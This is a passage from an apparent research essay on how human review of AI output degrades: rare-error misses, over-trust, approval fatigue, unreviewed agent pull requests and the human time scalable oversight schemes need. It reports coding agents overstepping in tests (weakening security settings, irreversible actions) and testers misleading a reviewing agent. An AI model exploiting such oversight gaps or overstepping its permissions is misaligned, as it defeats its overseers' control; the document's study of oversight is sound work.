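Reviewers with too little time can avoid longer hours and a backlog by checking each item less thoroughly, as in the Stripe example. Managers notice a backlog and have to pay for overtime, but a wrongly approved item looks like any other finished review until it causes trouble, often for someone else.

### Less time for each item

*Flow-by-Flow* cites research from patent offices on how having less time per item affects review. Examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Promotion presumably doesn't make examiners worse at their job, so the lost time is the likely cause.

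Better AI may not relieve this pressure if people also submit more. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 submissions a month, 4% of them harmful, and catch three quarters of the harmful ones. They then approve 10 harmful submissions a month. If AI triples the number of submissions and halves the harmful share, and reviewers still catch three quarters, they approve 15.

Reviewers would need three times the hours to keep catching 75%. If their hours stay the same, each submission gets a third of the time, and the share they catch falls to 37% under the exponential formula used earlier for checking time.

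| | Before AI | After AI, triple the hours | After AI, same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmful submissions | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Caught | 30 | 45 | 22 |
| Approved by mistake | 10 | 15 | 38 |

In the last column, harmful approvals have nearly quadrupled. The reviewers finish three times as many submissions in the same hours and catch fewer harmful ones than before, so a manager who sees only those two figures could easily conclude that review has become more efficient and submissions much safer.

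### Rare problems are easier to miss

Extra time would not solve the whole problem, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists many replications of this effect, including in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and weapons in baggage. According to the paper, the effect occurs because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become less willing to say that a doubtful object is a target. Experiments that slowed people down did little to help, so a longer review is not necessarily better.

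Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

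The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. A false alarm in the laboratory sends no real patient for more tests, so the radiologists may have flagged doubtful cases more freely there. They flagged 27% of healthy women in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have had the opposite effect, since the radiologists believed the clinic cases were real patients.

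Boredom may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether participants had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when Ts were rare. This was a dull online task, and radiologists have more reason to concentrate, but reading AI drafts that are nearly always right can also be dull.

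Some kinds of error are rare even when errors in general are common, and reviewers may be more likely to miss them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who corrects wrong dates every day could similarly overlook an invented source that turns up once a year.

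A more reliable AI would still leave fewer errors undetected. At Wolfe's miss rates, reviewers checking 10,000 items would miss 350 errors if there were 5,000 and 30 if there were 100, so cutting errors by a factor of 50 would cut misses by a factor of only about 12. The experiments tested visual search, and the effect could be larger or smaller for someone reading a contract or a patch.

### When reviewers trust the AI too much

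A reviewer can miss rare errors while knowing exactly how often they occur. Over-trust adds to the problem.

Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and critical. It is sensible to check a better tool less, as in the optimal-checking model, but the recruiters with the better AI seem to have checked too little.

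Lijo tested over-trust more directly, with the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. The model checked drafts of a financial brief with nine figures and could look up each figure in company filings. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

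Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a false rate of 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and it missed the wrong figure in nine of the 12 drafts that had one, leaving errors in 22.5% of the finished briefs. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors, based on the time penalties in the instructions.

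Skipping the check was the right decision for a reviewer who believed the 3% figure, because 3% is below the 4.5% threshold. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with an error.

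The experiment tested one AI model and no people, so it can't show how much a human reviewer would cut back. A person might check a few figures out of habit, but this model nearly always checked all nine or none. The model wasn't working through a long queue, though, so a wrong belief about the error rate can evidently harm review this much even without overload. Reviewers in a busy office have an added reason to accept an optimistic estimate of the error rate, because doing so lets them finish on time.

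### The cost of keeping someone alert

An employer might try to solve these problems by paying for accuracy. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose checking an item takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches every AI error, and the employer pays a fixed sum for each item that turns out to be correct. A reviewer who skips the check saves $1 and loses the payment only if the AI was wrong. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the payment must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. The minimum rises to $100 at an error rate of 1% and to $1,000 at 0.1%. The employer pays that sum for almost every item, because almost every item is correct even without a check.

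Yin, Su and Li prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes might slow the growth, but if they depend only on the accuracy of the final work, the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

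The proof doesn't cover an employer who pays reviewers for each AI error they catch. At a 1% error rate, paying $100 per error averages only $1 per item. But someone must then confirm that each reported error is real, and curl's bug bounty, which paid for vulnerabilities in a similar way, attracted reports of invented ones.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the employer puts a wrong AI answer in 5% of the items and pays the reviewer $20 for each one corrected, checking an item is worth $1 on average to the reviewer, however good the AI is. The employer must already know the right answers to those items, so reviewing them serves only to keep reviewers alert.

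These calculations assume that people check only for money, but many have other motives. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists' attention may not decline while they read real mammograms as it does in laboratory tasks. In one of their own experiments, untrained participants missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the search. Conscience probably helps most when reviewers can picture the person an error would hurt. The economic argument is more convincing for a reviewer approving routine code changes.

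According to Wharton's summary, an organisation may rationally respond by delaying better AI, dropping the human check and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable tool that keeps people engaged. It would do better with an AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, because reviewers could concentrate on those tasks.

### Fatigue from checking

An AI assistant can make each task easier and still tire people out. Fan, Liu and colleagues tested this in an experiment presented at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference, and reviewed in CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*. Sixty participants did three Python programming tasks, with and without AI help. The researchers used the same language model throughout but varied how participants interacted with it.

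AI help reduced participants' workload and made them faster and more often correct. The researchers built an index of "verification load" from signs such as failed runs, pauses, rewritten code and the time before the code first compiled. Verification load partly explained why stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next. But participants spent most of their time in a single session, so the experiment can't show whether the fatigue would make someone review worse by the end of a working week.

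By contrast, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found in an experiment that AI help increased developers' workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. They still had to work out what the code did, and they also had to compare the AI's explanation with their own. The results may conflict because the tasks differed. An assistant that writes code adds checking but also saves some work, while one that explains code saves much less because the developer still has to understand it.

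### Approving what a coding agent asks to do

Coding agents can ask a person for permission many times an hour. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledges that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably safe and an attentive user would approve those too. As with doctors' override rates, judging the quality of review requires knowing how many of the decisions were right.

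The developer site Hyrax reports that, in a test with commands known to be dangerous, Anthropic's human testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which checks commands in the new default mode, blocked 89%.

The testers missed five in six dangerous commands even at the start of a session, so fatigue may explain the later drop but not these early misses. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands, or they may have been unable to tell from a line of code that a command was dangerous. More rest would not help with either problem. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval, so an outside test would be useful.

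Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual commands by reflex. People might also reject a sound plan because they want something else, but the contrast between plans and commands suggests they are willing to review an agent's work when the decision seems worth their attention.

### Code that nobody reviewed

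Reviewers with too many pull requests can also leave some of them unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI, and 16% had at least one recorded review by a person.

Within the same projects, AI-written code gets almost the same level of supervision as human-written code, although these figures make it look far less supervised. The table compares 9,616 pull requests written by agents with 5,574 written by people, all from projects that had both.

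| Recorded review | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People therefore reviewed about the same share of the agents' code as of code by people. But about a quarter of human comments on the agents' code were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of those on code by people. A developer may have read the agent's code closely before opening the pull request, so a missing review on GitHub doesn't prove that nobody looked at it.

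*On Autopilot?* (2026) found even less recorded oversight when a person and an AI worked on a change together. Of these pull requests, 79% of those merged had no outside review or comment. When the contributor had no ownership of the code being changed, the share was 87%, and merging took about four hours on average.

Other data suggest that projects have become more careful. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. In the data from Duma and colleagues, however, more than two thirds of people's own pull requests had no human review, so the two studies evidently measured different things.

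A developer who asks an agent for code and then reviews it could be counted as either an independent reviewer or an author checking their own work. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that this classification alone determines whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code.

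Even if more pull requests get a review, each review may be less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Pull requests also waited 3.5 times as long for a review. The typical pull request did not get smaller, and the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

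Overloaded reviewers who have stopped looking closely could produce this pattern, but so could reviewers who have learned which agents to trust, or agents whose code has improved. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience even after accounting for the date, which makes general improvement in the agents a less likely explanation. But only 65% of reviewers showed the increase, and neither result shows how many bugs the reviewers approved.

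### Why short reviews don't prove that oversight is cheap

Approval rates and comment counts can't show whether a short review was careless, because reviewers approve more and comment less both when the work is good and when they review carelessly.

Recorded review time covers only the checking people did, and effective oversight may take much longer. Suppose a developer takes two seconds to approve each of 1,000 permission requests, or about 33 minutes in total. If understanding a command well enough to spot a dangerous one takes 20 seconds, proper review would take about five and a half hours. An organisation that budgets 33 minutes is assuming that reviewers will keep approving most of the dangerous commands.

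To measure the full effect of overload, an organisation would have to track the share of errors that reviewers catch as well as the time they spend. It can do this by planting known errors in the work under review, and Evans and colleagues showed that this method can work in a busy clinic. None of their radiologists reported noticing that an inserted mammogram was out of place, and the software kept the test cases out of the official results. Without the planted cases, the hospital would have had no quick way to learn that its radiologists were missing cancers they were able to see.

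## What scalable oversight schemes assume about human time

AI developers also pay people to judge AI output, but often to train the AI rather than to catch errors before someone uses the result. The main scalable oversight schemes all need human time for these judgements, but at different points.

### Where people spend their time

To train an AI on human comparisons, a developer has it produce several answers to the same request. A person reads the answers and picks the best, which is the step that takes human time. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the person's choices. The reward model can score new answers without a person, and the AI learns to produce answers that score well.

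In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out that people don't have to give feedback on every attempt the AI makes. Doing so would be impractical, since an AI can need weeks of play to learn a single video game. But people do keep giving feedback while the AI trains.

The method relies on the assumption, which Leike and colleagues make for many tasks, that judging a result is easier than producing it. They mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, because a person may have to work out the answer from scratch to judge whether "yes" is correct. For these questions, they suggest asking the AI for an explanation too, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one.

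AI critiques add a step to human judgement, because the person judging an answer also has to check the suspected flaws that a critic model lists. Building the critic takes human time too. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written programs, explained each bug, and checked that an existing critic sometimes missed it. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program.

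Recursive reward modelling trains a series of AIs on harder and harder tasks. As the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, people train the first AI with feedback they give without AI help, and each AI then helps them judge the work of the next. People spend time at every level, and nobody knows in advance how many levels a task will need.

In debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The scheme works only if true arguments tend to be more persuasive than false ones. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version in which one model answers, another criticises the answer, and the person judges only whether the criticism is valid. In longer versions, the models also criticise each other's criticisms.

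| Scheme | What the person judges | Other human work |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Which answer is best | More comparisons as training continues |
| AI critiques | An answer, with a list of suspected flaws | Examples and ratings to train the critic |
| Recursive reward modelling | An answer, with help from AI trained earlier | Judgements to train the AI at each level |
| Debate | Which argument is right, or whether a criticism is valid | Looking up disputed facts |

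### Three assumptions

As with any other review, the judging time needed for training is the number of judgements multiplied by the time each one takes. If a developer needs 50,000 judgements at 5 minutes each, the total is about 4,170 hours, or roughly two and a half people working full time for a year. If harder tasks raise the time per judgement to 12 minutes, the total is 10,000 hours, or about six people.

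These schemes stay practical as AI improves only if the time per judgement stays bounded and the number of judgements doesn't grow with the amount of output. People must also judge accurately in the time they have. A developer can always keep judgements short by setting a time limit, but accuracy may suffer.

The theory behind debate only loosely limits the time per judgement. Saunders and colleagues explain that it treats the person as a computer limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With help from two competing models of unlimited ability, such a computer could settle much harder questions than it could alone. But if judging time grew with the square of the length, a piece of work ten times as long would take 100 times as long to judge, so a 5-minute judgement would become one of more than eight hours.

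Some measured times are far above 5 minutes. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of AI-written code, although most of the programs were short. At that rate, 50,000 critiques would take about 41,700 hours. GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes to assess a piece of professional work, so 50,000 assessments would take about 91,000 hours. Choosing between two short answers is much quicker, so these figures matter mainly for training AI on long or specialised tasks.

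### Why training differs from a review queue

Even 91,000 hours of judging may be practical, because people need to judge only a sample of the AI's output, and the developer can spread that time over everything the AI does later. If the trained model answers a billion requests, 91,000 hours is about a third of a second per answer, and the original 4,170 hours is 0.015 seconds.

Reviewing answers as people use them takes far more human time. Checking 1% of those billion answers at 5 minutes each would take about 833,000 hours, or 200 times the original training effort.

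Clinical alerts and pull requests resemble this second kind of review. A doctor who receives a sepsis alert has to decide what to do about one patient, and can't do that just by knowing that the tool is right on average. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI agents that were almost equally accurate at auditing medical records. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one agent and 29.6% with the other. A hospital would have to keep reviewing a similar share of new cases for as long as it used either agent.

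Training also has no direct counterpart to induced volume, because the developer decides how many outputs to send to evaluators. A software maintainer can't control how many pull requests arrive, and the number rose in the Copilot Reviewer study, whatever the cause. The evidence from hospitals and software projects therefore doesn't show that the number of training judgements must grow with the AI's output.

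The number of judgements can still grow, because new models and new kinds of task may need fresh ones. CriticGPT's developers collected data for several months, over many versions of the model. If an AI needed 50,000 judgements for each of 20 kinds of work, the judgements would take about 83,300 hours at 5 minutes each. This total depends on how many kinds of work people want the AI to do, not on how often they use it.

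Spreading the cost also doesn't make individual judgements easier. If only a few specialists can assess a piece of work, even a well-funded developer may be unable to buy enough of their time. Training on long projects might then have to wait until they are available.

Sampling largely solves the problem of volume but makes accuracy more important, because training spreads evaluators' mistakes along with the benefits of their feedback. A reviewer who misses a bug in one pull request lets one bug through, but an evaluator who misses the same kind of bug throughout training may teach the AI to produce it. Saunders and colleagues distinguish occasional carelessness, which averages out with enough data, from systematic bias, which doesn't. If evaluators consistently prefer answers that only look right, the AI can learn to produce such answers.

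### Critiques found more flaws without saving time

Saunders and colleagues tested whether AI critiques help people notice flaws in summaries. OpenAI's contractors read a summary of some aspect of a longer text and wrote as many valid criticisms as they could. Some also saw criticisms from an AI model, any of which they could adopt with a click. An early test compared different amounts of this assistance.

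| AI criticisms shown | Minutes per summary | Criticisms found per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

The differences in time could be due to chance. With eight AI criticisms, people spent almost half as much time per criticism, but a developer who needed a judgement on every summary would pay for the same number of hours and get more thorough judgements. In the main experiment, AI help again had little effect on time, and each extra criticism people found was associated with about one more minute of work.

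That experiment included summaries that other contractors had written to mislead, each with a hard-to-spot flaw. People with help found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without, but they still missed it more than half the time.

The share of valid criticisms was about the same with help (71%) as without it (73%). But people submitted more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Anyone using those criticisms to correct the summaries would have had to deal with more false alarms.

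Many of the AI's criticisms were trivial. In one published example, a summary used "principals" instead of "principles". The model produced five separate criticisms of that word, two of which proposed adding a wrong letter. An evaluator would have had to read all five to learn about one spelling mistake.

Saunders and colleagues found some ways to save evaluators time. Help made people faster when they compared answers instead of writing criticisms, but AI-written criticisms improved their accuracy by too little to rule out chance. Highlighting quotations that supported a criticism saved a little under a minute. A much simpler program, which highlighted wording that the criticism shared with the text, saved almost as much. Evaluators evidently spent part of their time finding the relevant part of the text.

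#### CriticGPT's invented bugs

Two years later, CriticGPT was better at finding bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. McAleese and colleagues also tested the two together by giving contractors the model's comments as a starting point. The resulting critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone, and raters preferred them about 60% of the time.

The critiques contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the ones CriticGPT wrote alone, but more than the ones people wrote alone. Contractors often deleted the model's comments, which removed at least some of its false alarms. The study reports a median time of 50 minutes but doesn't compare times with and without help, so we can't tell whether this filtering took more time than the model saved.

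Designers of critics face the same choice as hospitals setting an alert threshold. Critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues developed a way to adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data. Finding out would require training models with different settings and comparing them, which they considered too expensive.

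CriticGPT was more clearly useful for choosing which ratings to repeat. The researchers ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person checked the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, a problem flagged in the critique substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second person gave ratings that low to only 6% of answers first rated flawless.

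A developer would have to recheck about four flagged answers to find one with a serious problem, compared with about 17 answers chosen without the critic. Three quarters of the flags led to no large change in the rating. Some of the difference between flagged and unflagged answers may come from people rating answers more harshly after reading a criticism.

CriticGPT's developers also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and they could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the model did not significantly improve their accuracy. The time limit kept judgements short, but they became less accurate as the problems got harder.

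These critics were much weaker than current models, so their results are mainly of historical interest. The missing time comparison matters more, because a developer can't learn from the number of bugs AI help finds whether it reduces the time people spend giving feedback.

### When extra research increases trust in wrong answers

More time helps only if people use it to find the AI's mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Most participants knew little about these subjects, so they had to evaluate answers they could not easily have produced themselves.

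In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with a GPT-3.5 model. When asked directly, the model answered three of the four correctly. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes per question, and their final answers were right 71% of the time. Copying the model's answers would have been much faster and slightly more accurate.

Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation, which resembles a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. They did better on questions where the model was wrong, as supporters of debate would hope, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

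The second study gave people more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions after reading GPT-4's answer to each and its reasons. They knew the AI was usually but not always right, and the researchers asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received an AI-written list of things to investigate.

People with the list were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. At 20 minutes per question, the participants would have spent about 1,700 hours on research to produce answers no more accurate than the GPT-4 answers they started with.

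On average, participants' research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. Participants who confirmed one of the AI's statements may have taken this as support for its conclusion, even though the mistake was elsewhere. The effect remained among later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right.

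Participants moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they noticed some of its mistakes. The lists may have failed partly because many of the suggested questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. The rest took time to follow up and were unlikely to reveal a mistake.

Ten other people answered the questions using web searches without AI. They averaged 73%, but the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study. This suggests that a developer might gain more by choosing good evaluators than by giving every evaluator the same assistant, though the group is too small to show that people judge better without AI.

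Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model beat both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less accurate. Some of the success may therefore have come from people answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. This strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

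The same problem affects experiments on debate. In several earlier studies, judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser, but the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A real AI may be right far more often, which would make it harder to do better than simply agreeing with it. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight scheme had helped human judges do better than an adviser of this kind based on a modern frontier model.

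The paper's main text doesn't compare how long people took with and without the extra help, so it can't show whether either form of help saved time at the same accuracy. But it does show that a developer shouldn't assume that 12-minute judgements are more accurate than 5-minute ones.

### A trial in which help saved time

In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit with a system that does most of the investigation before the reviewer starts. FactReview splits a research paper into separate claims, compares them with earlier publications, checks derivations, and sometimes runs the paper's code. Its report labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified and links it to the evidence. The reviewer decides whether to accept or reject the paper.

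Ten graduate students with reviewing experience tested FactReview on 36 papers. Three students reviewed each paper, one without help, one with a report from OpenAI's Codex agent and one with a report from FactReview. Review times run from opening the paper to submitting the review, so they include reading any report and checking its evidence.

| Help | Minutes per paper | Issues found per paper | Minutes per issue |
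|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 5.6 | 17.1 |
| Codex | 33.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| FactReview | 24.8 | 9.4 | 2.6 |

Reviewers with FactReview found more issues in about a quarter of the time. If the same saving applied to training judgements, 50,000 of them would take about 20,700 hours instead of 79,700. This trial is more relevant to AI training than one in which people answer trivia questions, because peer review and AI training can both require someone to judge long technical work.

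The time saving is more reliable than the increase in issues found. Reviewers received credit only for issues on a reference list, and FactReview's software had proposed many of the claims on that list. Annotators checked the claims and added missing ones, but the list may still favour the kinds of problem that FactReview looks for. A biased list couldn't explain the shorter times, and students using Codex also took 65% less time than those working alone.

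Even with FactReview, the reviewers probably missed or left out most of the known problems. The researchers drew their sample from 60 papers, whose reference lists of known problems averaged at least 22 issues each. Some of these were probably too minor to mention in a review, and reviewers may have missed others because they trusted FactReview's report. Across a larger set of 300 papers, FactReview labelled 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported, which gives reviewers little reason to recheck them.

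The trial results also don't include the number of wrong criticisms the students submitted. In a separate test, participants checked findings that were missing from the human reviews and accepted 84.6% of FactReview's, compared with 72.9% of Codex's. About one in seven of FactReview's extra findings was therefore wrong or impossible to confirm from the evidence. Most clinical alerts have a higher rate of false alarms, but an author would still have to answer these criticisms.

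The measured time may not include all the human work. A user normally approves FactReview's planned experiments and their cost, but in the trial the reports were ready before the students began. Approval would have to take more than an hour per paper to cancel the saving.

Saunders and colleagues asked people to keep looking for every flaw, so AI help led them to write more criticisms rather than finish earlier. FactReview's users could rely on the system's completed investigation, and its links showed them where to look. FactReview also ran on GPT-5.5, a far stronger model than those available in 2022. The trial doesn't show which of these differences explain the time saved, but it does show that AI help can shorten a long judgement considerably.

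A journal's submissions would have to grow to about 3.9 times their old number to use up the time saved. A developer training an AI could keep the number of judgements fixed and save the time, or spend it checking each answer more carefully.

### The novelty bottleneck

*The Novelty Bottleneck*, introduced earlier, argues that the human effort on a task grows in line with its size unless the AI can do the whole task alone. It treats a task as a series of decisions. Some are routine, so the AI can guess what the person wants. The others are novel, so the person has to explain. The total human effort is:

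human effort = number of decisions × (novel share + checking + correcting + dividing up the work)

The terms in brackets are average effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of explaining one novel decision. If these averages stay the same, a task with twice as many decisions takes twice as much human effort.

One simulation in *The Novelty Bottleneck* shows how much human time a better AI can save. Suppose a task has 1,000 decisions, 30% of them novel, and one unit of effort takes a minute.

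| Human minutes | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining novel decisions | 300 | 300 |
| Checking | 50 | 20 |
| Correcting mistakes | 490 | 39 |
| Total | 840 | 359 |

The stronger AI cuts the human time by more than half, mostly by making fewer mistakes and fixing more of them itself. The 300 minutes of explanation remain and now make up most of the work. With 2,000 decisions, every number in the table would double.

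The model's assumptions already imply that human effort grows this way, so the model doesn't prove that it must. The paper acknowledges this and lists ways the assumptions could fail. One general instruction might settle many decisions at once. Automated tests or mathematical proofs could check a large piece of work without a person inspecting all of it. An AI might also learn what someone wants during the task and ask fewer questions as it goes. The paper describes this last possibility as the most likely way for its argument to fail.

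Even where human effort grows in proportion to task size, the effort per decision can fall sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a person must check an AI agent's work often enough that each stretch between checks has at least an 80% chance of containing no mistakes. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, the person must check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a 1,000-step task. At 99.9%, the person must check only every 223 steps, or about four times in the same task. The number of checks would return to its old level only if tasks became about ten times as long.

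Training a reward model on a sample of human judgements weakens the argument further, because the model can apply those judgements to many new outputs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* replies that reusing knowledge across similar tasks makes some novel decisions routine, but people must still make the decisions that remain novel. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that human effort depends on how often new questions arise rather than on how much the AI produces.

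A developer could train a model on the curl maintainers' past decisions about which reported flaws count as vulnerabilities, and the model might then sort thousands of similar reports without further human judgements. But the maintainers have been raising their threshold, and the model would keep applying the old one until they judged new examples.

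## Ways to reduce total review time

A remedy can reduce total review time by cutting the number of items people check or the time each one takes, but it must not let many more errors through. Most remedies also create some work, such as auditing output that nobody reviews any more, which counts towards the total.

### Reviewing only the doubtful output

In the fact-checking experiment, selective review cut human time by two thirds and raised accuracy by automating the cases where the AI was confident. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimates how much selective review would save in financial services, using six kinds of document work, such as extracting a fund's terms or reconciling an account balance.

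Ahuja ran four AI models on this work, each set up in three ways. A reviewer would start with the answers the tool was least confident about and stop at a threshold chosen to leave errors in at most 1% of answers. Ahuja set the threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. The table also shows the share of answers people would have had to review if they had chosen the threshold knowing where the errors were.

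| What the tool does | Share to review | Share to review, with hindsight | Tests within the error limit | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 100% | 37.5% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 |
| Also cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 |
| Also checks its own answers | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 |

Citations and confidence ratings halved the share of answers that needed review. Ahuja describes the self-checking version as the only one that broke the error limit. It did so in four tests, but the version without self-checking also did in three. The tests were too small to show which of the two is safer. Each combination of model, task and setup produced about 70 scored answers on average, so a single missed error would be more than 1% of the half used for testing.

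Ahuja also concludes that thresholds set with hindsight understate the burden by a factor of about 2.7. That ratio comes from the plain tool, for which the share is 37.5% with hindsight thresholds and 100% with real ones. The ratio is only 1.2 for the tool with citations and confidence. For the self-checking version, the hindsight figure is higher, perhaps because the real thresholds sometimes let too many errors through.

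Ahuja counts 100% of the plain tool's answers as needing review because, without confidence ratings, a reviewer has no way to decide which to check first. The figure doesn't mean that the answers were bad, since every model got every answer right in all three setups when extracting fund terms.

The confidence ratings were not very informative either. Their AUROC averaged 0.63 for the tool with citations, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For summaries of real company filings it was 0.52, so sorting those summaries by confidence would work little better than picking them at random.

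Review time may also fall less than the number of answers reviewed does, because doubtful answers may take longer to check. If they take twice as long as the rest, reviewing only the doubtful 49% takes 66% of the original time. Someone must also check a sample of answers to set the threshold, and repeat this when the tool changes.

Reviewers can choose which actions to check by risk instead of confidence. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but a second AI agent reviewed them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, so only three reached a person. If a proper check takes 20 seconds,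 human review time falls from four hours to one minute.

In tests with invented scenarios, the reviewing agent blocked 90.3% of the actions in which Codex overstepped, such as weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. About one in ten would have gone ahead without anyone seeing it. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewing agent, and it never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

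Asking people to approve everything also has risks, though. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its users had written rules allowing every command that began with "python", and users can also turn approvals off entirely. Automatic review removes most of the interruptions that lead people to do this, but staff then have to test the reviewing agent for weaknesses and monitor its decisions.

### How many clean audits justify skipping review

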